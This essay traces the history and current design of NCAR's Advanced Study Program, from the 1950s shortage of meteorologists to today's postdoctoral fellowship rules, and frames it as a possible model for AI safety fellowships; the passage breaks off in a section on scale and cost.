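# NCAR's Advanced Study Program and visiting scientist programs: how they trained atmospheric researchers, and what they suggest for AI safety fellowships

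## The shortage of trained meteorologists and the founding of NCAR

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) is a research center in Boulder, Colorado, where scientists study weather, climate and the sun's effects on the earth. Most of its money comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a consortium of universities, has managed NCAR for NSF since 1960.

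Since the early 1960s NCAR has brought recent PhDs and visiting scientists to Boulder, chiefly through its Advanced Study Program (ASP), partly to enlarge a profession that had too few researchers. Organizers of fellowships in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, are now attempting something similar in a much younger field, and they can draw on NCAR's six decades of history. NCAR's future is uncertain. In December 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, promised to dismantle the center, which employed more than 830 people. In a letter published on January 23, 2026, NSF asked for ideas on how to move NCAR's work to other institutions (Colorado Public Radio, 2026).

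### What the Academy's committee found

In April 1956 Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, appointed a Committee on Meteorology to review research on the atmosphere. Six of its nine members came from outside meteorology. They soon concluded that they could not review the research without also considering who would do it, and they set up a working group on education and manpower. The Academy published the committee's interim report of January 25, 1958, as *Research and education in meteorology* (National Research Council, 1958). A year later the University Committee on Atmospheric Research, a committee of university departments, reprinted the report with its tables in *Preliminary Plans for a National Institute for Atmospheric Research* (1959).

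The working group counted about 5,300 meteorologists. Of these, 2,464 were in the civil service, 2,327 in the military, 347 in industry and 135 at colleges and universities. Roughly 90 percent were therefore government employees, which the committee thought a poor arrangement for advancing a science, since it believed that most young scientists disliked the idea of a government career. The group also compared the education of meteorologists with that of other scientists, in percent:

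| Field | Doctorate | Less than a bachelor's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers | 65.2 | 2.7 |
| Psychologists | 55.0 | 0.1 |
| Physicists | 51.1 | 1.7 |
| Chemists | 47.8 | 1.5 |
| Biologists | 46.6 | 0.1 |
| Mathematicians | 42.4 | 0.6 |
| Geologists | 16.6 | 3.0 |
| Meteorologists | 8.0 | 24.1 |

The comparison with physicists exaggerates how thinly qualified the research side of the field was. The percentages come mainly from an NSF survey of 1953–54, which covered anyone whom an employer, a professional society or the person's own judgment classed as a meteorologist. Weather Bureau field stations employed many people with little higher education, and enlisted men in the Air Force and Navy made forecasts. The committee attributed part of the gap to this loose use of the title. A better guide to the research side is an estimate that the University Committee on Atmospheric Research made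 a few months later. It found that about 300 people in the country, still a very small number, held a doctorate and described themselves as meteorologists or atmospheric physicists, and that around half of them worked at universities.

The field also had relatively few young people. Only about 8 percent of meteorologists were under 30, compared with 12 percent of scientists generally. A third were between 35 and 39, a bulge that the committee attributed to wartime training. The armed services had trained thousands of meteorologists during the Second World War, but only about a fifth of them stayed in the field.

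The committee blamed the shortage on poor communication with potential students. Few colleges taught meteorology, and most undergraduates knew it only from weathermen on television. By the time physics students learned that the atmosphere posed serious research problems, they had often chosen another specialty. Pay does not seem to have been the obstacle, since meteorologists with doctorates earned a median of $7,850 a year, the same as physicists with doctorates and $1,875 more than other meteorologists. Many departments could also have taken 50 to 100 percent more students.

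The committee judged fellowships to be either inadequate or ineffective in bringing young scientists into the field. Of about 900 fellowships that NSF had granted over six years, from the predoctoral to the faculty level, six had gone to meteorologists. The committee suspected that students in the field did not know what they could apply for, and did not accuse NSF of turning them away. It also noted that postdoctoral fellowships could attract scientists from related fields to meteorological problems.

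### The universities' answer

In late February 1958 the heads of the main meteorology departments, or their deputies, met in Los Angeles under Henry Houghton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and formed a university committee whose initials, UCAR, the later corporation kept. Seymour Hess of Florida State University led one of its working groups, on manpower. *The University Corporation and The National Center for Atmospheric Research 1960-1970* (Hallgren, 1974), a history that UCAR's trustees commissioned, describes the group's main recommendation as a large increase in fellowship programs, which NSF would fund and the universities would run.

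Within a month the group had learned that NSF could not reserve fellowships for a single field, and that universities already lacked enough qualified students to fill their assistantships, so extra stipends would do little. Hess and his colleagues turned to private foundations for a few fellowships generous enough to attract notice. The Ford Foundation did not give fellowships. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation seemed more receptive, and by October 1958 the committee had asked it for $45,000 to support ten graduate fellowships of $4,000 each.

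Sloan agreed to sponsor ten fellowships for 1959–60, for graduate students with a background in mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering or another physical science who wanted to apply it to the atmosphere. Departments planned to offer research assistantships to good applicants who missed the first ten, so the program would also help them recruit. The committee mailed 2,500 announcements. By April 1959, according to Hallgren, 59 people had applied and the award committee had made four awards. The number of applicants was encouraging for a field whose universities were graduating about ten PhDs a year, though it doesn't show how many of them would have chosen meteorology without the offer.

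Even ten fellowships a year would have fallen far short of what the departments thought was needed. They wanted to double the national research effort, which meant finding about 300 more scientists, and they estimated that universities should produce at least 50 to 60 PhDs a year. They also supported the national institute for atmospheric research that the Academy's committee had already proposed. They wanted it mainly for scientific reasons, because problems such as the circulation of the whole atmosphere required research aircraft, large computers and several disciplines at once, on a scale that no single department could manage without distorting its teaching. But they also expected the institute to attract established scientists from neighboring fields and to make atmospheric research visible to students.

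In June 1958 the University Committee on Atmospheric Research adopted the principle that most of the planned center's scientific staff should be "transient or only quasi-permanent". A physicist or chemist might hesitate to abandon a career for meteorology but accept a year or two on leave from a university to work on a hard problem with excellent equipment. In 1959 the planners added that such visits could have effects that lasted after the visitor went home. NCAR's later visitor programs grew out of that claim, for which the planners had no evidence beyond their own experience of how scientists work.

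### The fear of draining the universities

Because the field had so few researchers, a new institute was likely to take its staff from the university departments that trained meteorologists. In April 1958, while the working groups were drafting their report, the estimate for the institute was 300 people after five years. Houghton and Morris Neiburger, of the University of California at Los Angeles, objected that this was too many and would strip the universities of professional meteorologists. Horace Byers of the University of Chicago responded by cutting the figure to 200. He also pointed out, as Hallgren recounts, that many of the 200 would be computer staff, electronics technicians and engineers rather than meteorologists.

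Byers's second point mattered more than the cut. By February 1959 the planned staff had grown to 550, well above the number that had alarmed Houghton and Neiburger, but only 108 were to be scientists. About half of the scientists would be trained in the atmospheric sciences, and the rest would come from physics, mathematics, chemistry and engineering. About half of all 108 would be visitors. On these assumptions, the institute needed only 25 to 30 permanent scientists from meteorology and related fields by 1965. Over the same six years, universities would graduate about 60 PhDs in meteorology even if their output never rose, twice as many as the institute needed.

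The sum is correct, but it does not settle the worry. The University Committee on Atmospheric Research had itself written in June 1958 that too few people were being trained even to replace those leaving the field if it did not grow. If that was so, there was no surplus of 60 to draw on. The planners also conceded that they wanted to recruit experienced scientists rather than fill the institute with new PhDs. New graduates would replace those scientists in the departments, which would keep the university posts filled but would not maintain the quality of teaching in the meantime. The plan was safe for the universities only if the institute and the fellowships brought more students into the field. The planners expected this, and reported that a few physical science majors had already transferred to meteorology because of the prospect of such an institute.

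The temporary staff was a partial safeguard, because professors on leave would return to their universities. That safeguard weakened as the planned share of visitors fell from most of the scientists in June 1958 to half in February 1959. In March 1960 the trustees who were recruiting a director met Walter Orr Roberts, the astronomer who ran the High Altitude Observatory in Colorado. They agreed with him that the center should be a strong central laboratory with a permanent staff and its own research programs, though they still wanted it to encourage university research.

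University departments also worried about money. In July 1958 Houghton wrote to the Departments of Commerce and Defense on behalf of fourteen universities, warning that they would hesitate to sponsor a national center if it led the government to cut support for their own research. Both replied with assurances. In September 1959 the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, doubted that a central facility was a better use of effort than more research at the universities, and it authorized no more than $500,000 for a small planning group.

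The universities had incorporated UCAR in March 1959. The trustees offered Roberts the directorship in April 1960, and UCAR signed its contract with NSF that June. The vigorous recruiting that followed displeased some heads of university departments in 1961, according to Hallgren, who cites a letter from Hess, the man who had led the search for fellowships. She doesn't say how many people the departments lost, so it is hard to say whether the damage that Houghton and Neiburger had feared was large. One of the five goals in NCAR's ten-year plan of November 1961 was to widen opportunities for postdoctoral work through short appointments in Boulder. The Advanced Study Program later became the main program for that work.

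### Fellows, visitors and the problem of credit

A postdoctoral fellow is a researcher with a recent PhD who holds a fixed-term appointment. At ASP, the term is up to two years and the fellow chooses the project. A long visit is a stay of several months to a year by someone who keeps a job or stays enrolled elsewhere. In AI, a residency is a fixed-term research job at a laboratory or institute that is meant to train the person who holds it. The Sloan awards paid for graduate study at a university, so they fit none of these categories.

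Counting the people who pass through such programs is easier than measuring what difference the programs made to them. Suppose 100 young scientists apply to an imaginary center, which appoints the ten it thinks best. Ten years later, eight of the ten are still doing atmospheric research, and so are 45 of the 90 rejected applicants. If the fellows would otherwise have stayed at the same rate as the rejected applicants, five would have stayed anyway and the center kept three more in the field. But it chose the ten because they were unusually able and keen. If seven would have stayed without a fellowship, the center kept only one. The other two in the apparent gain of three come from a selection effect, which is a difference in outcomes that arises because a program picked people who would have done well anyway.

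The counterfactual is what would have happened to the ten without the fellowship. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it from people who resemble the fellows as closely as possible. The counterfactual for the whole field can differ from the one for the fellows, as the quarrel over recruiting shows. A scientist who moves from a Chicago department to Boulder increases NCAR's staff but not the number of atmospheric scientists. A chemist who comes for a year, goes home and keeps working on clouds adds one to the field, even though she is no longer on NCAR's payroll. It is also hard to know which ties between researchers would have formed anyway, since two people who met in Boulder might have met at a conference a year later.

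NCAR's founders were trying to enlarge a field of about 300 researchers and connect it with physics, chemistry and mathematics. Did the program NCAR built to do this add people and connections that the field would otherwise have lacked?

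## Archival records of the program's first decade

### From summer visits to a seminar series

Before NCAR had a program for visiting scientists, several came for the summer of 1961, from UCAR's member universities and elsewhere, while the center was moving into temporary quarters in an armory at the University of Colorado. According to Hallgren, NCAR's director, Walter Orr Roberts, told the trustees that the visits were highly effective and that the center's first publications would come from joint work by visitors and permanent staff.

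That year the trustees also asked a committee under Morris Neiburger to consider how NCAR and the universities should share people. Neiburger had warned in 1958 that a large center would strip the universities of meteorologists, but his committee recommended giving Roberts as much discretion as possible until there was enough experience to write detailed rules. He was to judge an appointment mainly by whether it advanced the atmospheric sciences as a whole, and a visitor should neither gain nor lose by coming. The trustees approved a formal policy on visiting scientists in October 1962.

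Most of the early visitors stayed for a summer or less, which was little time to learn a new field. The planners of 1958 had imagined stays of a year or two. In the fall of 1963 NCAR proposed a program with longer stays, built around formal lecture-seminars where senior scholars would present advanced research topics. It would take people with recent doctorates, along with some who had held theirs for longer but had had little chance to do research. They would hear about a wide variety of atmospheric problems and have time to pursue some of them in depth. NCAR hoped that some participants would come from neighboring sciences, and it planned to make about ten one-year appointments each year.

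Hallgren doesn't explain why NCAR included the older PhDs. Most meteorologists then worked for the government, many as forecasters, so NCAR may have been thinking of people who had gone straight from graduate school into operational work.

Sources differ slightly on when the program began. The caption to UCAR's archive photograph *Early NCAR postgraduate seminar, 1963* dates the lecture series to 1963 and says it soon became the Advanced Study Program. Hallgren puts the proposal in the fall of 1963 and the first appointments in 1964, and UCAR celebrated the program's fiftieth anniversary in 2014. These dates are compatible if the seminars started in late 1963 and the first fellows arrived the next year. By 1964 the program had also drafted an annual report, which the archives hold as NCAR Archives' *Annual report advanced study program [draft], 1964*.

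### Philip Thompson and the case for outsiders

In October 1963 the trustees authorized Roberts to put Philip Thompson in charge of the new program and, if necessary, to relieve him as head of the Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences, the division that did NCAR's research on weather and the lower atmosphere. William Kellogg took over the laboratory. NCAR had moved one of its most senior scientists to a program that could afford three appointments in its first year. Hallgren gives no reason for the change. Roberts may have thought the program important enough to need Thompson, or he may have wanted a new head for the laboratory.

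Thompson (1922–1994) was a theorist who had spent much of his career in the Air Force. The catalog entry for his papers at the American Institute of Physics, *Thompson, Philip Duncan*, lists his posts. He directed a project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1946–47. From 1954 to 1958 he headed the development division of the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit, where the military and the Weather Bureau worked together on forecasting by computer. He then led a project at the International Meteorological Institute in Stockholm. Roberts nominated him as associate director in October 1960, when Thompson was still a lieutenant colonel stationed in Sweden. The Air Force assigned him to NCAR from July 1961 until he retired in September 1962.

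He knew the people whom a new center would want to hire. His correspondents included the mathematician John von Neumann and the meteorologists Jule Charney and Carl-Gustaf Rossby. A biographical note in the NCAR Archives, *Thompson, Philip Duncan*, credits him and Roberts with recruiting leading scientists to Boulder in the early 1960s. The recruiting displeased some department heads, and the letter Hallgren cites as evidence, from Seymour Hess of Florida State University in May 1961, was addressed to Thompson. Two years later Thompson was in charge of a program whose members would leave after a year, which made it much less likely to drain a department. Hallgren does not connect the complaint to the program, though Thompson can hardly have forgotten it.

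Thompson's research on numerical weather prediction suggests why NCAR wanted physicists and mathematicians. In this method, a computer starts from measurements of wind, pressure and temperature and steps the equations of fluid motion forward in time. Physicists had long known the basic equations, but solving them was difficult, and a mathematician could help with that without forecasting experience.

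NCAR's other research also drew on neighboring fields. By 1964 the Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences was concentrating on the general circulation (the worldwide pattern of winds), which is largely a problem in fluid dynamics, on cloud physics, and on how trace gases and small particles enter and leave the air, which is a problem in chemistry. Few meteorologists of the time had advanced training in fluid dynamics, physics or chemistry, since most had no doctorate. A scientist already trained in physics might need only a year of seminars and daily contact with meteorologists to find a useful problem, whereas training a new meteorologist to the same level in physics would take far longer.

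That reasoning also helps explain why the program combined lectures with time for research instead of assigning each newcomer to a project. A physicist who arrived knowing little about the atmosphere could not say in advance which atmospheric problem suited him, and a staff scientist choosing for him would probably have picked from the staff's own list. NCAR already worked this way to some extent. When reviewers noticed in 1962 that the Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences leaned toward chemistry and physical meteorology, NCAR did not consider the imbalance serious, because its scientists' interests, rather than a formula, had shaped the laboratory's program.

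In March 1958 the university committee debated whether the future center should be a laboratory that supplied facilities or a think tank like the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose members choose their own work. NCAR became mainly a laboratory, with aircraft, balloons and large computers. The Advanced Study Program was closer to the Institute, which Thompson knew at first hand, although Hallgren doesn't say where Thompson got the idea. According to NSF NCAR, the program still has no research area that is primarily its own, and it still invites postdoctoral fellows from a variety of disciplines.

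Relying on outsiders had a drawback. In 1968 a committee of UCAR's member universities that reviewed NCAR's work every year concluded that all of the center's groups should pay more attention to the whole atmosphere and to the meteorological side of their work. It wanted some programs to bring in synoptic meteorologists, who study weather systems from observations made at the same time over a wide area. The criticism covered all of NCAR, and the Advanced Study Program had too few people to be more than a small part of the problem. But any field that recruits heavily from neighboring fields runs the risk that newcomers will continue their old work with new examples, as physicists might go on doing physics with atmospheric examples.

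### Three fellows, then ten

In 1964 NCAR made three postdoctoral appointments instead of the planned ten. Hallgren attributes the shortfall to a general lack of money. For the fiscal year that began in July 1964, NCAR had asked for $13.6 million for its operations, plus $11.3 million for a large computer. It received $7.8 million and no computer. Appointments rose to five for 1965–66 and reached ten for 1966–67. Hallgren doesn't give the program's budget, so the fellows' share of NCAR's spending is unknown.

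The figures add up to 18 appointments and may also count some people twice. NCAR originally planned one-year appointments, but UCAR's *The Nineteen Sixties* (2010) describes the program that grew out of the seminars as bringing researchers to Boulder for one to two years. If the ten fellows for 1966–67 include some who stayed for a second year, fewer than ten new people arrived that year.

Ten fellows was a large number for the field. In the late 1950s, ten places would have been about enough for every new meteorology PhD in the country. By 1966 they were not, because more universities were awarding doctorates, and NCAR wanted some of its fellows from other sciences in any case. But ten was a small number for NCAR, whose planners in 1959 had expected more than five times as many visiting scientists by 1965.

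Other visitors made up some of the difference. The High Altitude Observatory, which merged with NCAR at the end of 1961, had brought in a senior scientist each year since 1956 to review its work, including the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar in 1960. In 1963 UCAR committed money to a visiting post in honor of Rossby. The American Meteorological Society would choose the holder, who would spend six months at NCAR. In 1965 the representatives of UCAR's member universities agreed that NCAR could become a research institute of the World Meteorological Organization, which would mean accepting foreign visitors nominated by that organization. Hallgren gives neither an annual count of visitors nor a list of their institutions, so we can't calculate from her history how close the center came to the original plan.

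NCAR also sent its own scientists to universities. In October 1965, a committee of trustees endorsed an arrangement under which an NCAR scientist could hold a three-year affiliate professorship at a university. The scientist would spend at least one full semester there, with NCAR paying half the salary, and could make shorter visits of up to six weeks a year at NCAR's full expense. This suited departments that were afraid of losing teachers to Boulder, and it let graduate students meet NCAR scientists without leaving their universities.

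By then the center's staff had become more permanent than its founders intended. In March 1966 the members' evaluation committee recommended procedures to ensure that a substantial part of the research staff turned over steadily. The Advanced Study Program was one of the few parts of NCAR where short appointments were still the norm.

The same committee started an argument about NCAR's purpose by saying that its main objective should be major research achievements on the most important problems of the atmosphere. Roberts and several university representatives objected that this changed the original plan, under which NCAR was to raise the standard of atmospheric research as a whole and respond to the universities' needs. The committee replied that NCAR would help the universities most efficiently by setting high standards and working with their scientists on joint programs. The representatives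 accepted the report, and the trustees passed its sections to their own committees and to the staff.

The argument mattered for the fellowships. A laboratory that wants results on a chosen set of problems would normally prefer a permanent scientist, who stays long enough to finish the work, to a newcomer who spends part of a one-year appointment attending lectures. The case for fellows is much stronger if the aim is to improve research everywhere, because a scientist who leaves for a university still serves that aim.

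### Private money and a building

Some of NCAR's educational work depended on private donors. UCAR revived its graduate fellowships in 1963 with $20,000 from the Kettering Foundation. The selection committee, which included Thompson, made two awards that year and one new award in 1964. A $30,000 grant from the Max C. Fleischmann Foundation of Nevada kept the fellowships going through 1966–67. By 1970 UCAR was supporting them with small gifts from companies and $15,000 from its own reserves.

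The Fleischmann Foundation also paid for most of the Advanced Study Program's building. Roberts applied to the foundation in January 1967, and it granted $100,000 that spring, but the building cost more than that. When work began in September 1968, contributions totaled $177,800, with $125,000 from the foundation, $25,000 each from UCAR's reserves and the El Pomar Foundation, and $2,800 from the building contractors. NSF deeded an acre of land for the site and agreed to pay the building's running costs. In July 1969 the program moved in, along with the office of UCAR's president.

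Having its own building made the program visible at NCAR and brought its members together. It may also have separated them from the staff scientists in the main laboratory, whom they had come partly to meet. Hallgren doesn't say whether the fellows kept offices elsewhere at NCAR. The program later moved into the main laboratory, according to UCAR's history, which doesn't include the reason.

### The summer colloquia

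The postdoctoral appointments came too late in a scientist's training to address the shortage at its source, since anyone with a doctorate had already chosen a field. From 1966 the Advanced Study Program also held summer colloquia, each on a topic of fundamental interest in atmospheric science, at which senior scientists lectured and graduate students took part. That year NCAR also started two other summer courses for graduate students, an eight-week course on using aircraft for research and a similar one on high-speed computers.

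The colloquia resembled a six-week seminar that the Institute for Solar-Terrestrial Research, part of Roberts's observatory, had held ten years earlier, in 1956. The seminar covered how the sun affects the weather and brought together 25 participants from across the country for formal sessions and informal discussion. The American Meteorological Society co-sponsored it, and NSF paid part of the cost. Some of the same people were responsible for both, since the observatory and the University of Colorado's astro-geophysics department jointly sponsored several of the later colloquia. However, Hallgren does not describe the seminar as a model for the colloquia, and its participants were not necessarily students.

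Hallgren also omits the topics, lecturers and attendance of the 1960s colloquia. UCAR's *A seedbed of greatness* (2014), an article for the program's anniversary, reports that the colloquia took place almost every year from 1966 and describes the one held in 2014. It ran from July 21 to August 6 and covered uncertainty in climate change research. Scientists agreed that greenhouse gases from human activity were raising global temperatures, but they were much less sure how the climate would change in particular regions. The sessions examined uncertainty across the whole problem, because researchers who study one part of it, such as regional climate or a society's vulnerability, can misjudge which uncertainties matter most.

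Linda Mearns, a senior scientist at NCAR, was the lead organizer of the 2014 colloquium. She wanted to train young scientists to think across disciplines and to give them tools to handle uncertainty rigorously. The students included Julio Herrera Estrada of Princeton University and Elizabeth Lewis of Newcastle University in England, and some of them presented their research at a poster session over dinner. The colloquia usually include a shorter meeting for established researchers, typically lasting several days in the middle of the program, so that students can meet the people working on the subject. UCAR's article doesn't mention any publication from the 2014 colloquium.

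Lance Bosart of the University at Albany, who helped lead the 2012 colloquium, told UCAR that universities find such events difficult to organize and that NCAR has the resources and experience to do it. He was speaking as an organizer in an article celebrating the program, but his point is plausible for the 1960s, when most departments were small and few could have brought together lecturers on a specialized topic for several weeks.

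### Hallgren's sources

Most of this history comes from a book by Hallgren. UCAR's trustees decided in 1970 to pay for a history, partly to record the details while the founders still remembered them. Hallgren taped interviews with trustees and staff, read the governing boards' minutes and the correspondence of Henry Houghton, UCAR's first chairman, and finished in 1974. Her preface describes the book as both an introduction for outsiders and an in-house guide to the corporation's records.

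Hallgren reports matters that do not flatter her sponsors, including the departments' displeasure over recruiting, the repeated budget cuts and the evaluation committee's criticisms, some of which were unwelcome to Roberts. The book's limits come mainly from its sources. Board minutes are good evidence of what the trustees decided, when and at what cost, and the account of the Fleischmann building, for example, is detailed and footnoted. But the trustees seldom discussed individual fellows. The Advanced Study Program takes up only a few paragraphs, and Hallgren gives no reference for the numbers of appointments. She does not list the fellows' names or disciplines, or what they did afterwards. Readers can therefore establish that NCAR hoped to attract physicists and mathematicians, but not how many of the first 18 appointments went to them.

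UCAR's evaluators might have filled some of these gaps. In March 1965 their committee planned to design a review of the postdoctoral fellowships and other activities after it had dealt with NCAR's research, goals and facilities. For research it adopted a procedure like NSF's, in which anonymous scientists would judge written descriptions of a third of the projects each year. The program's report to the committee, *NCAR Advanced Study Program* (1966), survives among Thompson's papers in the NCAR Archives. Hallgren describes the committee's findings on research, staffing and facilities at some length but mentions none on the fellowships. Even a favorable finding would have had limited value if the committee had used its procedure for research, because judging a fellow's project doesn't show what the fellow would have done elsewhere.

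The anniversary article is less careful. UCAR wrote in 2014 that more than 500 alumni of the postdoctoral program "now occupy prominent positions" in the atmospheric sciences. At ten new fellows a year, the program would have appointed about 500 people in its first fifty years, and some of the earliest must have retired or died by 2014. UCAR may have meant that the program had more than 500 alumni in all, many of them successful. The figure suggests that the program's long-run average was close to ten a year, though the article gives no annual numbers. Hallgren's history ends in 1970, and the article doesn't cover the early 1970s.

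The Advanced Study Program cannot have caused the early growth of doctoral programs in the atmospheric sciences, because it did not appoint its first fellows until 1964. When UCAR began, its 14 members were almost the only American universities with such programs. By 1962 others had started them, and between 20 and 25 institutions had an interest in the field. If the Advanced Study Program contributed to the expansion, it would have done so later, when the new departments needed professors. UCAR had 23 members by April 1966, and it had already considered relaxing its rule that a new member must have awarded two doctorates in three years, because some applicants had only just started their programs.

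Former fellows could have filled some of those posts, or NCAR could have kept the best fellows. Hallgren names only one person who left the program for another position during the decade. William Swinbank left in 1969 to direct the National Hail Research Experiment, a large field study of hailstorms that NCAR managed for NSF. She doesn't say whether he had been a fellow, but the job suggests that he was already an established scientist, and it was at NCAR.

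## How the fellowships and visits work

NCAR designed the seminars of 1963 to help scientists from other fields find an atmospheric problem worth working on. Applicants to the Advanced Study Program now have to propose a research problem before they arrive. The program also draws on a wider range of fields than it did then, including biology, economics and other social sciences.

The rules for fellows are in NCAR's *Postdoctoral Fellows Handbook* and the latest call for applications (deadline October 25, 2026) from the center, which now calls itself NSF NCAR. NCAR explains the purpose of some rules, but the purpose of others has to be inferred from how they work.

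### The proposal

An applicant submits a cover letter, a curriculum vitae and a research proposal of no more than three pages. The proposal must explain what the applicant would study, why NCAR is a good place to study it, and what wider benefits the research might have. NCAR's scientists may discuss the center's priorities with applicants and give general guidance, but they may not help write proposals or comment on drafts.

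NSF NCAR doesn't explain this ban. It probably helps the selectors judge the applicant's own ideas, since originality and independence are among the main qualities they look for. It also limits the advantage of applicants who already know someone in Boulder. Applicants who don't can ask the program's staff for an introduction, and the staff scheduled three online question sessions for September 2026.

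The rule makes it harder for outsiders to apply. A physicist who has never worked on the atmosphere must find a suitable problem and defend it in three pages, without specific feedback from people who know the subject. Under the original plan, the same physicist could have spent some months in seminars first. NCAR may now get fewer newcomers to the field as a result, but it publishes no figures on fellows' previous fields that would show this.

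Scientists in the relevant parts of NCAR assess the applications. They consider each applicant's scientific ability, fit with NCAR's research, likelihood of becoming a leader in the field, and ability to work well in a team. Because fellows are chosen partly for their leadership potential, any later count of former fellows in senior positions would probably reflect this selection as well as any effect of the program.

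The 2026 call also gives applicants less freedom than the 2025 call. In 2025, NSF NCAR stated in *Prospective Applicants* that it expected all fellows to choose their own research directions. It left that statement out in 2026, although it still promises fellows considerable freedom and makes them responsible for designing their projects. It also now asks applicants to explain how their work supports "Building National Resilience", the first theme of its strategic plan. Examples include research on dangerous storms, wildfires, water supplies, extreme temperatures and the magnetic storms that can damage equipment.

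NSF NCAR accepts fundamental research that would support resilience only in the long run, so most atmospheric research could probably qualify. But a mathematician who wants to study turbulence for its own sake now has to argue that the work would eventually support resilience, which NCAR did not require a year earlier.

### Who appoints the fellow, and where the fellow works

ASP appoints its fellows, and they don't belong to any lead scientist's project. NCAR expects them to define their own projects and take responsibility for finishing them. Most postdoctoral researchers, including some at NCAR, work on a project designed by a lead scientist, who wins a grant, hires a recent PhD and supervises the work the grant describes.

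This matters most when a plan changes. Suppose a fellow comes to study how dust affects clouds and finds after two months that a colleague's aircraft measurements raise a better question. A project leader who had promised a sponsor results on dust might have to refuse a change of topic. An ASP fellow can usually switch, and NCAR encourages fellows to consider all their opportunities before they commit to a project.

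The arrangement also has a drawback. A postdoc on a funded project joins a team that already has data and code, under a leader who needs the work to succeed, while an ASP fellow's host has less at stake. A fellow who picks a poor problem might take most of a year to realize it, and some of the program's reviews seem intended to prevent that.

Fellows sit in host divisions rather than together. A fellow's host division is the NCAR laboratory or division that best matches their research. If a successful applicant has no contact there, ASP's staff find one. The host division provides everyday computer support and, more importantly, colleagues who work on similar problems and can answer questions over lunch.

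When ASP had its own building, fellows risked losing touch with the staff scientists. Fellows now work in different parts of Boulder and may seldom meet one another. ASP's office is in the Mesa Laboratory in the south of the city, while the atmospheric chemists and storm scientists work at the Foothills Laboratory in the northeast. A chemist and a climate modeler from the same cohort could go weeks without running into each other.

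NCAR requires fellows to move to Boulder and work there full time. It gives no reason, but the program's design depends on their being there, since fellows who worked from home would lose much of the contact with their hosts. UCAR, the fellows' legal employer, also asks those who leave voluntarily within a year to repay part of their moving expenses.

Fellows are less independent in practice than they are formally, because ASP and the host divide responsibility for them. All the fellows share ASP's small allocation of time on NCAR's supercomputers, which is intended mainly for testing programs and running an occasional single simulation. A fellow who needs many long simulations has to get the computer time from the host's laboratory, which therefore has some influence over which large projects are possible, even though it didn't appoint the fellow.

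Before submitting a paper, a fellow must also send a draft to ASP's science advisor and get comments from at least one NCAR colleague who is not a coauthor. UCAR makes its divisions responsible for the quality of their manuscripts, and this rule lets ASP meet that duty without having to judge papers on every subject itself. It also gives the fellow another reader, perhaps someone they would not otherwise have met.

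### Reviews and the end of the fellowship

In the first week, a fellow has a formal meeting with the program's science advisor or director to discuss expectations and any concerns. They meet again within three months to go over any changes to the research proposal, agree on a work plan for the first year and discuss the fellow's development plan, a document about career goals and the training needed to reach them. The host may attend both meetings.

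The three-month deadline falls an eighth of the way through a two-year fellowship, so fellows have time to explore without drifting for long. It also eases the requirement for a complete proposal in advance. A newcomer can arrive with one idea, talk to people in several divisions and return to the program with a better one.

Every two weeks the fellows meet for research reviews. Each fellow presents once a year and fills in a feedback form each month. NCAR asks speakers to concentrate on why they chose the problem, how they plan to solve it and why it matters, rather than on results. They can talk about work that has barely begun or has gone wrong. A fellow studying hail might explain why the size of hailstones is hard to forecast, and which of two kinds of radar data she should use, before she has any findings.

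NCAR wants the reviews to produce advice and new collaborations, interest fellows in other disciplines and train them to explain their work. The emphasis on motivation and strategy suits those aims, because a solar physicist may have little to say about a statistical table in a paper on rainfall but can ask whether the method makes sense. The timing also helps, because advice on a plan is more useful than criticism of a finished study. Over two years, a fellow in a group of fourteen would present twice and hear roughly 26 presentations by others, if everyone attended and kept to the schedule, so most of the benefit would come from listening and commenting.

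At the end of the first year, the fellow writes an evaluation and a plan for the second. ASP's managers consider the host's comments, but only the fellow and the program's science advisor or director attend the evaluation meeting. A successful fellow moves to a higher grade. If a fellow is unsuccessful, NCAR may end the appointment or set short-term goals and check progress often.

NCAR invites the host to the earlier meetings but not to this one, and it doesn't explain why. One advantage is that a fellow can describe problems with the host to someone who has power over the appointment. In an ordinary postdoctoral job, the supervisor often decides on renewal too, which makes complaints risky. The host still has some influence over the decision, since their written comments count.

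The appointment ends after two years at most. Shortly before it ends, the fellow completes another evaluation and discusses the move to a new position. During the fellowship, ASP runs workshops on academic applications, interviews, and turning an academic CV into a résumé for private employers. The firm time limit frees places for others and fits the founders' wish that some staff be temporary and take what they learned to universities. NCAR hopes that the working relationships fellows form in Boulder will last after they leave.

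Two years is short for research that needs a new instrument or a field campaign, and fellows spend part of the second year looking for their next job. The short appointment also limits how they can seek funding. They may join grant proposals, but usually with an NCAR staff scientist as leader, because a grant could outlast the fellow's appointment. Fellows who want to lead a proposal must go through additional steps.

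Fellows must also serve on at least one committee each year or do something similar, such as mentoring or public outreach. The committees organize the research reviews, social and professional contacts, career workshops and lectures. NCAR says it expects fellows to be engaged members of its community. It lists just three people in the ASP office, a science advisor and two administrators, and fellows do some of the organizing that would otherwise require a larger staff.

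### Visits, colloquia and lectures

ASP also lets graduate students visit for 3 to 12 months. A student whose thesis depends on one of NCAR's computer models can spend that time near the people who built it, and the student's professor gains a link to the center. Unlike a postdoctoral appointment, the visit comes early enough to change the thesis, though most applicants have presumably already chosen atmospheric research.

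Through faculty fellowships, university professors spend time at NCAR and NCAR scientists spend time at universities. The visits to universities resemble the affiliate professorships of 1965. Faculty exchanges do little to increase the number of researchers, since everyone involved already has a job in the field. They are valuable because they create connections and let visiting scientists teach students in departments that lack their specialty.

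The summer colloquia are shorter and reach more people. Established scientists also come for the Thompson Lectures, named after the program's first head. Fellows can serve on the lecture committee, which is one way for someone a year out of graduate school to get to know a senior scientist. Two or three times a year, fellows can also compete for funding from an assembly of NCAR's early-career scientists to invite their own visitors.

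These routes suit different stages of a career, and one person could use several of them. A student might attend a colloquium, return for a six-month visit, win a fellowship and later come back as a professor. This makes it difficult to separate one program's effect on a career from the others'. If former fellows were surveyed about whether NCAR had helped them, their answers would partly reflect any visits they made before and after the fellowship.

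### Scale, selection and cost

NSF NCAR counts more than 600 postdoctoral scientists in over sixty years, an average of about ten a year. If each stayed for two years, about twenty would be in residence at once.

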